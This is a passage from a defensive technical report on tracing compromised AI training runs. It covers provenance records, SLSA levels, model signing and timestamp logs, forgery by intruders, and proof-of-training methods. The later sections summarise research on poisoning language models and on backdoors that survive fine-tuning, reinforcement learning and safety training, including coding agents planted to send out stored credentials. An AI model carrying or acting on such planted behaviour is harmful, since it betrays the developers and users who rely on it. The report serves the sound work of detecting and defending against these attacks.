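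Mining the infrastructure's own logs would detect that copy, since low-level logs can cover every file access, but they are much harder to interpret. A log might show that process 48213 on node017 read a certain file at 08:31, and someone would then have to work out that the file was one of 600 pieces of a particular checkpoint. Google already logged access to its data comprehensively and was exploring this method in 2024, so that it would not have to rely on its AI platforms alone for the list of inputs. The logs are also useful to an investigator because they include accesses by processes other than training jobs, so they will show an intruder overwriting a checkpoint unless the intruder can edit them.

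The strictest method is to run each job in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records everything the job uses and blocks access to anything outside a declared list of inputs and outputs. The list should therefore be complete. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat this as the ideal, but it works only if the organisation requires every team to run every job this way. They also expect training to be difficult and costly to sandbox fully, partly because it relies on specialised hardware.

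Declared inputs need hashes as well as names, even in a sandbox, because a list of permitted names would not have caught OpenAI's substituted container image.

An operator can use library logging to get the names of models and datasets, and access logs to find whatever the libraries did not record. Chaudhuri and colleagues similarly suggest that logs from dataset storage could fill in a provenance document and reduce the need for a sandbox. A sandbox is more practical for short, scripted jobs such as quantisation and data conversion. Cesarano and Monperrus class these steps as deterministic, so the operator can also rerun them later and compare hashes.

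Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that any of this is hard to add to existing training workflows. They advise starting by giving every model and dataset a unique identifier and making sure that nobody can alter a version once it has an identifier.

#### Experiment trackers

Many teams already have part of the record in an experiment tracker, software such as MLflow or Weights & Biases that engineers use to compare runs. Cesarano and Monperrus regard trackers as the main software for recording the provenance of trained checkpoints. A tracker typically stores the run's settings, references to its datasets, some details of the infrastructure, and measurements such as the training error. Vonderhaar and colleagues examined five trackers and concluded that they handle versions and settings well but were not designed for less common items such as preprocessing steps.

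A tracker usually runs on top of the training library. Pocock (2021) argued in *Tribuo* that such a tracker may miss some of what a script does with its data, or that its entry may stop matching the model it describes. Tribuo, a machine-learning library from Oracle, avoids these problems by storing the record inside the model. It automatically records the data transformations, the algorithm and its settings, the random seeds and a SHA-256 hash of the training data. A model that combines several others carries a record for each of them. But an intruder who replaces the model file also replaces the record, so an operator who adopts this design should keep a second copy of the record elsewhere.

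There is little published evidence on how much tracking slows a large run. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes a tracker called yProv4ML and a study with Oak Ridge National Laboratory that trained models with 100 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 8 to 128 graphics processors of the Frontier supercomputer. The paper reports that an example provenance file was 39.82 megabytes as text, and that moving its measurements into a compact numerical format reduced the total to 2.74 megabytes. It notes that collecting provenance often hurts performance, but does not report how much yProv4ML slowed the training.

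The file sizes suggest that storage is not the obstacle. Moving the measurements to a better format shrank that example by over 90%, and an investigator needs few of those measurements. The minimum record above would fit in a few kilobytes, not counting its lockfile and any lists of data hashes.

Hashing is a more plausible source of delay, as it was in OPEN-1B. That project hashed the run's state at every step, but tracing requires hashes only of saved checkpoints, which may be hours apart. At a gigabyte per second, one CPU core would take about 17 minutes to hash a one-terabyte checkpoint, and the graphics processors could keep training meanwhile.

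yProv4ML treats each logged item as an output of the run unless the engineer marks it as an input. If an engineer logs the base model without marking it, the lineage graph will show the base model as an output of the run, and a search for models derived from that base will miss the new one. An operator can catch this error by checking for "outputs" that existed before the run began.

### SLSA provenance statements

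An organisation can keep these records in any format, but a standard one is easier to share and to search with existing tools. SLSA (currently version 1.2) includes a format for provenance. In SLSA's terms, a training run is a "build".

A statement in this format has three layers. The outermost is an envelope that carries a signature. Inside it is a statement layer from in-toto, a framework for attestations about how people produce software. This layer gives a name and a hash for each file that the attestation describes, following in-toto's *Statement layer specification*. The innermost layer is the provenance, which has one part that defines the build and another that describes the particular run. The items in the minimum record fit into these layers as follows.

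| Item in the minimum record | Place in an SLSA statement | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Output hashes | `subject` | Yes |
| Type of derivation | `buildType` | Yes |
| Settings that the user chose | `externalParameters` | Yes |
| The training platform | `builder.id` | Yes |
| Individual hosts, account | `internalParameters` | No |
| Run identity, start and end | `invocationId`, `startedOn`, `finishedOn` | No |
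| Code, image, packages, datasets, parent models, other contributing models | `resolvedDependencies` | No |
| Links to logs | `byproducts` | No |

A statement can therefore comply with SLSA without giving a start time or naming any parent model. Even at its strictest current build level, SLSA describes the completeness of the dependency list as "best effort". That is reasonable for its main purpose of letting a customer check that a program came from the expected source code by the expected process. An operator that wants to trace an intrusion should make the optional fields compulsory in its own rules.

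The required `builder.id` identifies an entire platform, which may have thousands of machines. If the intruder controlled twelve of them, the operator cannot tell from this field which runs used those twelve. The operator can record individual hosts in `internalParameters`, which SLSA intends partly for incident response. Software reading a statement must treat an empty field the same as a missing one, so an operator who wants to record that a model has no parents must write an explicit value instead of leaving the list empty.

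#### Models with several parents

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto are unsuitable for AI lineage because they "model single-parent, deterministic transformations". If that were right, neither could describe a merged or distilled model, and operators would need a new format to trace one.

The current specification does not bear this out. The `resolvedDependencies` field is a list, and SLSA places no limit on its length. A distilled model could have this entry, in which the operator has chosen the names of the roles:

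```
"resolvedDependencies": [
  {"name": "teacher-v3",    "digest": {"sha256": "a1f0…"},
   "annotations": {"role": "teacher"}},
  {"name": "small-base-v1", "digest": {"sha256": "77c2…"},
   "annotations": {"role": "initial weights"}},
  {"name": "distil-set-v9", "digest": {"sha256": "0be4…"},
   "annotations": {"role": "training data"}}
]
```

SLSA's general model of attestations describes the links between files as a hypergraph, in which one link can connect any number of files. The older in-toto format for one production step also allows several inputs, which it lists in a field called "materials", according to *attestation format*, documentation from the software-security company Xygeni. Ordinary programs have many inputs too, so it is unsurprising that these formats allow them. The 48 projects that Cesarano and Monperrus measured declare 4,664 direct dependencies, an average of 97 each.

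SLSA also does not require a build to be deterministic. It says that others can rebuild the file "if desired", and a statement about a training run is just as valid if a second run would give different weights. In that case, however, nobody can check the statement by repeating the run.

Some of the criticism is still valid. SLSA has no standard vocabulary for the roles in the example above, so one company might write "teacher" where another writes "distillation source", and software that searches both companies' records would have to translate between the terms. The list is also unordered, so operators have to record the proportions of a merge between two models in the parameters. The provenance format also has no field for what Cesarano and Monperrus call policy decisions, such as the test score that determined which checkpoint went into production. Operators can work around all of these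 gaps by agreeing on conventions, which is much less work than designing a new format.

### Provenance or a bill of materials

The main alternative to SLSA provenance is an AI bill of materials in the CycloneDX or SPDX format. Chaudhuri and colleagues leaned towards SLSA because it can hold the same supply-chain information, and the rest of a bill of materials usually appears in the model card anyway.

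There is also a good case for the bill of materials. A provenance statement describes a process and needs someone who can vouch for it, whereas a bill of materials describes a finished product, including parts that nobody at the organisation built. An operator who downloads a model with no provenance can therefore still list the model and its hash. A bill of materials also suits the most common type of alert, a newly announced flaw in a library. Chaudhuri and colleagues themselves credit bills of materials with helping companies track vulnerabilities and licences.

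Software can connect bills of materials into a graph if, for example, the bill for model B lists model A by hash and model A has its own bill. Cesarano and Monperrus object that bills of materials describe individual items without connecting them this way, which is true of many that people write today.

When a cluster is compromised, the more serious problem is that a component list seldom records when and where a model was produced. Recent versions of CycloneDX and SPDX have optional sections for describing how something was made, and an operator could use them to record both.

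An organisation can keep both a bill of materials and SLSA provenance. PS.3.2 in the NIST guidance mentions both as ways to hold provenance data. Xygeni's documentation notes that the in-toto envelope can carry a CycloneDX or SPDX document in place of SLSA provenance, so an operator can attach both kinds of document to the same model hash. It is sensible to have the training system write provenance for each run, and to generate the bill of materials from that provenance when a model goes into a product. An operator cannot do the reverse, because the hosts and times of a run cannot be recovered from a list of components alone.

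### Finding what the record missed

Even good capture software leaves gaps in the record, though these gaps tend to leave traces. They arise because training is less orderly than an ordinary software build. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe it as often a series of improvised steps, sometimes across several systems, that no central configuration records.

The clearest sign of a gap in the records is a file of weights in storage with no matching record. An engineer may have made a copy by hand, a job may have bypassed the normal pipeline, or an intruder may have put the file there. An up-to-date inventory is meant to prevent late discoveries like the extra checkpoint OpenAI found after locking the rest of its suspect model family.

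A run's record may identify the parent model only by a label, such as "support-base, latest". If that label pointed to three different checkpoints during March, the investigator has to treat all three as possible parents unless an access log shows which one the job opened.

Manual restarts produce contradictions in the recorded dates and step numbers. Suppose a run crashes at 02:10 and an engineer restarts it from a saved checkpoint without going through the tracker. The registry (the organisation's catalogue of models and their records) will show that the run ended at 02:10 but kept producing checkpoints until noon. If the tracker instead records the restart as a new run, the registry will list the model as having no parent, even though its first checkpoint is from step 42,000.

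Data can also enter a run after it has begun. Because training is expensive, many libraries let engineers feed new data or code into a job without stopping it, a practice Chaudhuri and colleagues call "sideloading". A list of inputs compiled at the start will omit these additions. The storage logs will record the undeclared files that the job read, and the amount of text processed may exceed what the declared datasets could supply.

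An operator can look for all of these with a routine check that reconciles storage with the registry:

1. List every file of weights in shared storage, on cluster disks, in backups and in the organisation's accounts on outside model hubs. Include adapters and quantised copies.
2. Hash each new or modified file, and look for the hash among the registry's outputs and import records. Less often, perhaps monthly, hash every file again, because an intruder can replace a file without changing its name, size or date.
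3. Flag files that have no record, and records whose files have vanished or now have a different hash.
4. Look up every parent, dataset and contributing model in each new record. Flag any entry that has no hash, or whose hash matches nothing in the registry. Flag any dataset version that has different hashes in different records.
5. Compare the registry with the logs of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. Every job that used the training processors for more than a few minutes should have a run record, and the time on every checkpoint should fall within its run.
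6. For a sample of runs, compare the declared inputs with the storage access logs.
7. Assign each flagged item to a named person, and stop anyone from using it as a base model until that person has explained it.

Chaudhuri and colleagues envisage automatic rules that use a model's provenance to decide whether a team may put that model into production or train another from it. The rules would block disallowed training before the team had paid for it.

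Suppose the check finds 1,200 files, of which 1,140 match a record. Another 40 are quantised copies from a conversion script that never wrote to the registry, so someone fixes the script and adds the missing records. Nobody can explain the remaining 20. If an intrusion were discovered the next day, the operator would have to treat those 20 files and anything derived from them as suspect, even if the intruder never touched them. They are easier to investigate now, while the people who may have made them still remember doing it.

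Booth and colleagues accept that developers cannot fully track every stage of data collection, processing and training, and they advise documenting whatever the secure practices do not cover. In a provenance record, that means entering "unknown" with a date and a reason, so that a later investigator can tell a known gap from an oversight.

The check can also pass when it should fail, because an intruder who can write to both the storage and the registry could make them match. The operator should therefore run the comparison from a machine outside the training environment, using a copy of the registry that no account on the cluster can change.

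## Protecting the record from the compromise it must describe

An intruder who controls a training cluster may also control the records it produces. In the invented example, the intruder held cluster-a from 2 to 16 March, and the run support-ft-0412 finished there on 13 March. If the intruder changed the dates in the run's record to February, the model would appear to predate the break-in, and an operator who trusted the record would clear the model.

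An intruder can mislead the operator by changing a correct record after the run, feeding false information to the recording software during the run, or running a job that leaves no record. Signatures and outside copies protect against later changes, but if a record was false when written, a signature only preserves the error. To catch a record that was false from the start, the operator needs evidence from a system the intruder did not control. A missing record shows up only when someone compares the records with an independent list of jobs or files, or when the operator's systems block any model without a record from loading.

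### What a signature proves

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a tool for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its format. Signing works as follows:

1. Software hashes every file that belongs to the model, including the weights and the configuration.
2. It writes the hashes into a list.
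3. It signs the whole list with a private key.
4. It saves the signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.

To verify the model, a user hashes the files again, compares the results with the list, and checks the signature using the matching public key. The user must also check whose key it is, because an intruder who replaces a model can sign the replacement with their own key and produce a valid signature.

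A successful signature check proves that the holder of the expected key signed exactly these files. Like a hash kept out of the intruder's reach, it can clear a model that finished training before the break-in, if the key was never on the cluster. Signing also protects provenance records. An in-toto statement puts the record and the hashes of the output files under one signature, so an intruder can't attach a clean run's record to a different model.

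A signature does not show that the weights were sound when someone signed them. When Google announced the tool's first stable version in April 2025, it wrote that the tool's guarantee holds "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised".

Version 1.1 added support for keys held on hardware devices in October 2025. In July 2026 the project's lead, Mihai Maruseac, said on OpenSSF's podcast *What’s in the SOSS?* (2026) that version 1.2 would come soon and that a second major version was being designed. NVIDIA and Kaggle already use the tool on their public model hubs.

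Each signature file currently holds a single claim, such as "model B is a quantised copy of model A", so a model with a long history could come with tens of these files. The project plans to combine them in the second version. One proposal would put each signed claim on its own line of a single file, but Maruseac pointed out that somebody could delete a line. Deleting the line about quantisation would remove model B from the list of model A's descendants, and every remaining signature would still verify. A further signature over the complete set of lines would expose the deletion.

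### How a log fixes the time of a signature

A signature alone does not prove when it was made. An intruder who steals a long-lived key on 5 March can sign a false record and backdate it to 20 February.

The tool's recommended signing service, Sigstore, avoids long-lived keys. The person or job signing first proves its identity to an ordinary login provider. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that links this identity to a temporary key. The software signs with the key and discards it. A separate service, called a timestamp authority, signs a statement of the current time, and Sigstore records the signature in its public log, Rekor. According to Sigstore's documentation, a verifier accepts the signature only if the trusted time falls within the certificate's validity period.

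Rekor is append-only, so its operator can add entries but cannot remove or change one without detection. It arranges them in a Merkle tree, the same structure that can reduce billions of training examples to one hash, and each new entry changes the hash at the top. Anyone who kept an earlier top hash can demand a short proof that the current tree still contains every earlier entry. The operator could still try to show different trees to different people. Google's announcement said that a public log makes this impossible, but that is true only if people compare what they have seen. Outside parties called witnesses can do this by checking and signing each new top hash.

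Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, an October 2025 announcement of the log's second version, said that witnessing would soon be part of the log, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* lists it as a feature. Rekor also no longer supplies timestamps itself, so signers now need the separate timestamp authority. NVIDIA's signing software will not use the new log unless an authority is configured. This is a sensible default because, without a trusted time, an investigator cannot tell whether a signature was made before or after an intrusion.

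The timestamp proves that the signed record existed by a certain moment, but not when the run took place. An intruder can therefore delay a signature but cannot backdate it, which is enough to expose the trick with support-ft-0412. A record that gives a February finish date but was first timestamped on 13 March needs explaining. The operator should have its platform sign every record within minutes of the run's end so that such gaps stand out.

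Operators must keep the records themselves, because the second version of Rekor does not store attestations. If an intruder deletes the only copy, the log can show that a record existed but not what was in it. The new version also has no search index, so investigators should keep each proof of inclusion with its record. Sigstore's documentation also suggests that operators monitor the log for entries signed with their own identity. An entry that the training platform appears to have signed on a night when it ran no jobs suggests that someone has stolen its credentials.

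A company that does not want to publish the timing of its training runs can keep a private log instead. But if the cluster's administrators also run the log, one stolen administrator account could compromise both. Sending the log's top value to an outside timestamp authority every hour would restore most of the protection while revealing almost nothing.

### Signing checkpoints during the run

If software signs only the finished model, an intruder can still swap the checkpoint from which a run resumes. Maruseac said in the OpenSSF interview that interns had sabotaged other interns' training jobs this way. The training software can prevent this by signing each checkpoint when saving it and verifying the signature before resuming.

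Chaudhuri and colleagues recommended signing every checkpoint of a long job on shared machines, but they left the feature off by default in Google's signing library because checkpoints can be huge and signing them adds delays. Almost all of the delay comes from hashing, since the key signs only a short list of hashes. They were exploring ways to do the hashing in parallel.

Signed checkpoints can also show which part of a run is suspect. Suppose a run lasted from 20 February to 10 March, the platform signed and timestamped one checkpoint a day, and investigators first believe the intruder arrived after the 1 March checkpoint. If that checkpoint's signature still verifies, the operator needs to suspect only the later part of the run. If investigators then discover that the intruder had arrived by 25 February, they can use the same timestamps to move the cut-off to 24 February.

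Verifying checkpoints mainly protects against attackers who can write to storage but do not control the job. An attacker who controls the machine can skip the check and resume from any weights.

### SLSA levels and who writes the record

A record is only as reliable as the system that wrote it. The SLSA specification, introduced earlier as a provenance format, also defines levels for how difficult a record is to forge. SLSA's *Build* describes these levels for software builds, but an operator can apply them to training runs.

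| Level | What the platform must do | What it takes to forge a record |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | There may be no record to forge |
| L1 | Generate a record automatically, with or without a signature | Almost nothing |
| L2 | Run the job on a hosted service that generates and signs the record | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| L3 | Also isolate jobs from one another and keep the signing key out of their reach | Exploiting a flaw that is beyond most attackers |

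SLSA's higher levels require a record generator outside the control of whoever starts the job, because that person chooses the code the job runs. If the generator ran inside the job, that code could change the record or copy the signing key. SLSA's *Producing artifacts* still allows the job to supply the list of dependencies at Level 2, which is where a training record names its datasets and parent models. A Level 2 record can therefore carry a genuine platform signature even if the job supplied a false list of parents. At Level 3, the platform must generate or verify the fields itself, except for the names and hashes of the output files.

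In an attack on ordinary software on 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files with valid attestations. The attack later spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), malicious code inside the legitimate release job took the job's signing credential from memory. The attestations still correctly named the source repository and the release process. Some reports described them as SLSA Level 3, but the platform did not isolate jobs well enough to qualify. A platform that met Level 3 would have blocked this attack.

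Level 3 would not have stopped the second attack. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, reports that on 1 June someone used a Red Hat employee's compromised account to add malicious code to several repositories without review. The normal release process then built at least 32 malicious packages and correctly recorded how it had built them. A well-isolated platform would have done the same, because it builds the code it receives.

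Google also guards against unreviewed code with Binary Authorization for Borg, which allows only authorised programs to run on Borg, the system that manages its production clusters. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, several people must review each code change, a hardened service must build the program, and nobody can alter a job's configuration alone. An intruder with one engineer's account should therefore be unable to run a modified training program, but might still be able to tamper with the data that an approved program reads.

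### Why long training jobs rarely reach the highest level

SLSA's isolation rules suit a ten-minute software build on a fresh virtual machine. Level 3 requires a new environment for every job, forbids one job from influencing the next, and requires the platform to record any outside interaction that could affect the result. A large training run constantly breaks these expectations. It may run for weeks on thousands of linked processors, restart from files an earlier job left behind, and take in new data halfway through. Engineers also log in to repair it.

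Chaudhuri and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the industry would need reusable training services to reach the higher levels. These services would have to support specialised processors and write the record outside the user's control. An engineer would submit data and settings to the service instead of running arbitrary code on the cluster.

Google, meanwhile, was starting with a more modest step, signing records that tie each model to the service account that trained it (an account belonging to an application rather than a person). This would let it check every model against the expected key and detect an insider who overwrote one. It also hoped to extract the list of inputs from storage logs, which have a further advantage here because they come from a different system than the one that ran the job.

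### When the compromised environment signs the record

Cesarano and Monperrus raise a more basic objection, which is that a backdoored checkpoint will still have a valid chain of attestations if an attacker produces it on a compromised but legitimate training cluster. Repeating the run usually won't expose the backdoor either. In their view, SLSA and in-toto only "relocate" the problem, since users must now trust whoever signed the attestation instead of the file.

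To trace a compromise, an operator only needs the signed record to be correct about where and when the run took place and what went into it, including any parent models. An accurate record of a poisoned run on cluster-a on 12 March puts the model in the affected set, even though an attestation cannot show that a model is safe.

Having a separate service write and sign the records also helps, because a small service that does nothing else is easier to defend than a cluster where hundreds of people run their own code. The service still depends on information from other systems. The scheduler can report which machines it assigned, and the storage system can report which files it delivered, but often only the job can supply the name of the reward model it used. Investigators should scrutinize fields that came from the job alone most closely.

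Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking the hashes of repeatable steps, such as quantisation, so that less of the process depends on trust. For the training itself, there are four further kinds of evidence.

#### Storage and network logs

If the storage service runs under a separate account with its own administrators, it can log every read and write without relying on the training machines. An investigator can compare this log with the run's record. The record for support-ft-0412 lists 21:38 on 13 March as the time the run wrote its final checkpoint. Suppose the storage log also shows a write to that file at 02:14 the next morning, from a machine that did not take part in the run. That would mean somebody had replaced or altered the model, whatever the registry now contains.

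Network logs can reveal a parent model that a training run's record omits. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. If a job downloaded that much from another team's storage and its record lists no parent model, the record is probably incomplete.

Google's comprehensive logging shows that this evidence is available at very large scale, and most of the work is in interpreting it. The May software attack shows how useful a simple independent log can be. Both release jobs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure", and according to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have caught the attack within minutes.

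Logs record that a job read a file, but not what it did with the contents. If malicious code runs inside a job and opens only the files the job normally opens, the logs will look ordinary. They will also miss data that machines passed to each other or read from a local copy.

#### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an area of memory that even the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read or change. The processor hashes the program as it loads it, then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An outsider can compare the hash with that of the approved training program. An intruder who controls the operating system cannot make the chip sign the approved hash for a modified program without breaking the enclave, which researchers have done with several earlier designs.

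Some graphics processors support hardware attestation, but Cesarano and Monperrus judged in 2026 that it was not yet available at the scale of the largest training runs. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, tried a smaller version on a single workstation. They put only the software that selected the training data and prepared the calculations for checking inside an enclave, and left most of the intermediate calculations outside. To cover a full run, an operator would need suitable processors throughout the cluster, protected links between them, and a training program that engineers could not patch while it was running.

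Even then, an approved program that trains on poisoned data still produces a valid attestation. Akgül and colleagues note that enclaves alone cannot settle disputes about which data a run used. The training program would have to hash its data inside the enclave and include the hash in the signed statement.

#### Proof-of-training

Proof-of-training schemes use the run's own history as evidence. The trainer saves the data, the training program and a series of checkpoints, and a verifier later repeats some of the stretches between checkpoints. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, write the relation between one checkpoint and the next as

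$$M_{i+1} = M_i + T_i(M_i, D_i) + z_i$$

where $M_i$ is a checkpoint, $D_i$ is the data used after it, $T_i$ is the update that the training program computes, and $z_i$ is the small random error from the hardware. The size of $z_i$ has a known limit. If the verifier's result differs from the saved checkpoint by more than this limit allows, something other than the recorded program and data changed the weights.

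The verifier needs all the saved material and has to rerun part of the training. Replaying 20 of 1,000 equal stretches takes about 2% of the original compute. If an intruder tampered with 50 stretches, 20 random checks have about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance falls to 2% if only one was tampered with. An investigator who knows the exposure window can have a much better chance of finding the tampering by replaying the stretches inside it.

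These schemes have a poor security record. Other researchers forged training histories that passed the replay test, and Chang and colleagues broke a newer scheme that relied on statistical patterns in the checkpoints. They proposed a replacement and tested it on classical neural networks and datasets. OPEN-1B, the largest replayable run described earlier, had 1.6 billion parameters. Its training is slower but exactly repeatable, which removes the random error and lets a verifier detect any difference.

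Most of this research also addresses a different problem. Chang and colleagues want to help a court or patent office tell a model's real owner from a thief who never trained it. An intruder inside the cluster has a genuine training history to show, and a scheme for detecting fake histories would correctly accept it. Chang and colleagues' method also picks the most convincing of several rival histories, whereas an operator investigating its own cluster has only one.

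*PoTS* (2025) is closer to what an operator needs because it lets an auditor, such as a team supervisor, check individual steps while a language model is training. The aim is to detect backdoors without having to review the whole training history. Like any replay, the check requires a trustworthy copy of the intended data and program.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the private information in it. For fine-tuning, the trainer publishes commitments, which are short values that fix the starting weights, the data and the settings without disclosing them. The trainer then generates a proof that each update follows from the committed inputs. A verifier can check the proof without repeating the training or trusting the machine that did it.

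The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a model's answer to a single question, because training is long, often involves randomness, and each step depends on the previous ones. Published systems for language models therefore focus on training adapters, which changes only a small set of extra weights.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) reports results for models of up to 13 billion parameters on one graphics processor. For the slowest of these models, proving a single training step on a single example took 249 seconds, and preparing the commitments took another 554. At that rate, 1,000 such steps would take more than nine days. Verification took less than four seconds.

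Akgül and colleagues report a much shorter proving time of 17 to 31 seconds per step. Their system combines the proofs for all steps into one file of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a verifier can check in under a fifth of a second. Their largest training mixture had 200,000 examples, processed 64 at a time, so proving one pass through it would take roughly 15 to 27 hours if the steps were proved in sequence. The proofs require simplified arithmetic, which made the fine-tuned models 2 to 3% worse at predicting text on the standard measure. Even the smallest model in *VeriLoRA* took more than four and a half minutes for a step with one example, so an operator should measure proving time on its own models before relying on either set of figures.

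In tracing, these proofs are most useful for establishing which base model an adapter came from. If the commitment to the starting weights matches a known base model, the trainer cannot claim the adapter came from a different one. The proofs do not show whether the data were harmless, which cluster ran the training, or on what date. They also cannot help if the intruder chose the committed data.

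The term "proof of training" is sometimes used for a weaker claim. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed model reaches a stated score on a public set of text. A verifier can confirm that the trainer did not inflate the score or swap the model, but learns nothing about how the model was trained, so a backdoored model that performs normally on that text would pass.

### Which evidence survives which compromise

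Most operators can do without the last two methods at first. It is cheaper to have the scheduler's control system write the records, send storage logs to an account that no cluster administrator can change, and get timestamps from outside the company.

The table shows which evidence an investigator can still use, depending on what the intruder controlled. "Job" means control of the code inside one run, and "host" means full control of a machine. An intruder with cluster administrator access can change any machine, the scheduler and the cluster's own disks, and one who controls the signing service can sign anything.

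| Evidence | Job | Host | Cluster administrator | Signing service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record that the job wrote about itself | No | No | No | Only from an independent copy |
| Record that the platform wrote and signed at SLSA Level 3 | Yes | Partly, as the host may have reported false details | No, if the administrator controls the platform | Only from an independent copy |
| Record or checkpoint with an outside timestamp from before the intrusion | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a copy survives | Yes, if the timestamp authority is separate |
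| Storage and network logs in a separate account | Yes | Yes, for traffic that left the host | Yes, if the administrator cannot edit them | Yes |
| Hardware attestation | Yes, for which program started | Yes, unless the enclave is broken | Yes, unless the enclave is broken | Yes, as the chip has its own key |
| Replay from saved checkpoints and data | Yes, if clean copies of the data and program survive | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if those copies are outside the cluster | Yes, if their hashes are also stored elsewhere |
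| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Yes, for commitments made before the intrusion | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the commitments have an outside timestamp |

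## Which kinds of derivation pass a compromise on

A reliable record can show that one model was derived from another, but not that the damage carried over. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November post on Microsoft's security blog, describes how a poisoned dataset or a poisoned model checkpoint can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. An operator therefore has to trace forward from tampered datasets as well as tampered models, and it helps to know how often planted behaviour survives each kind of derivation.

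Researchers usually measure whether a compromise passes to a derived model by planting a backdoor in a model, deriving a new model from it using clean data, and testing the new model on inputs that meet the attacker's chosen condition. The attack success rate is the share of those inputs on which the new model does what the attacker planned. As a control, researchers also test the same inputs without the condition.

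### From a tampered dataset to a model

An intruder needs to change very little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, on a large body of general text.) They planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

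The same team found a similar pattern when fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the team increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. An operator therefore cannot clear a model just because the intruder edited only one of the 10,000 files it was trained on.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test this. Hu, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then used only clean data to train each one to carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The largest model still ran the attacker's command in about 92% of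 tests and behaved normally on clean inputs. The attack succeeded more often in larger models, so results from small models may understate the risk for large ones.

### From a base model to a fine-tuned one

Fine-tuning on clean data usually weakens a backdoor, but how much varies widely. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made three open coding models send stored credentials to an attacker. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, first with 3,000 updates of fine-tuning on clean programming tasks and then with 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software bugs. The tasks used for planting, clean training and testing did not overlap. The table gives attack success rates on 100 test inputs.

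| Model size (parameters) | After planting | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well | After both stages, if the attacker had prepared the backdoor to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

For the last column, the team trained the backdoored models further before the clean stages to help the backdoor survive them. The team had no access to the developer's data. An operator who expects fine-tuning to remove most of a backdoor is assuming that the intruder did not prepare for fine-tuning.

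Even the lower rates are dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

Two other experiments found that more of the backdoor survived fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), researchers fine-tuned compromised agents on up to 5,000 clean examples, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in a customer-service test and 100% of the time in a web-browsing test.

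The experiments differ in too many ways to identify what caused the spread. In *Malice in Agentland*, a quarter to a half of the data used to plant the backdoors was poisoned, which may have made them unusually strong. In the customer-service experiment, only 70 of the clean examples came from the airline tasks, so the model had little training to correct its behaviour on those tasks.

Souly and colleagues also continued pretraining a compromised model with 6.9 billion parameters on clean text. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text, even though every version of the backdoor had worked almost perfectly at the start. An operator therefore can't assume that a descendant is safe after a fixed number of clean training steps.

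Ordinary performance tests do not reveal an inherited compromise either. In *MetaBackdoor*, the model fine-tuned from a compromised base sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, against 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary backdoor and the one with the prepared backdoor each solved 27 of 300 programming tasks after both stages of training, but the attack succeeded almost four times as often on the model with the prepared backdoor.

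Zhan and colleagues found no successes in one version of their test, for the smallest model with the ordinary backdoor. But a model with a true success rate of 2% would show no successes on 100 inputs about 13% of the time. A clean result is even weaker evidence when the investigator does not know the attacker's condition.

### Safety training and reinforcement learning

Safety training has a poor record of removing backdoors. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Anthropic tried a range of safety-training methods in its "sleeper agents" experiments, published in 2024, and none removed the planted behaviour.

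Later work on reinforcement learning with ordinary tasks found much the same. In the table above, this training changed the success rate of the ordinary backdoor by at most one input in 100. In another version of the test, the rate for the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12%, which could be chance with so few inputs. Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear whether such increases are reproducible. They also note that reinforcement learning in *Malice in Agentland* made agents better at their tasks but barely changed the attack success rate.

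A likely reason is that the training tasks never meet the attacker's condition, so the model never shows the planted behaviour during training and never loses reward for it.

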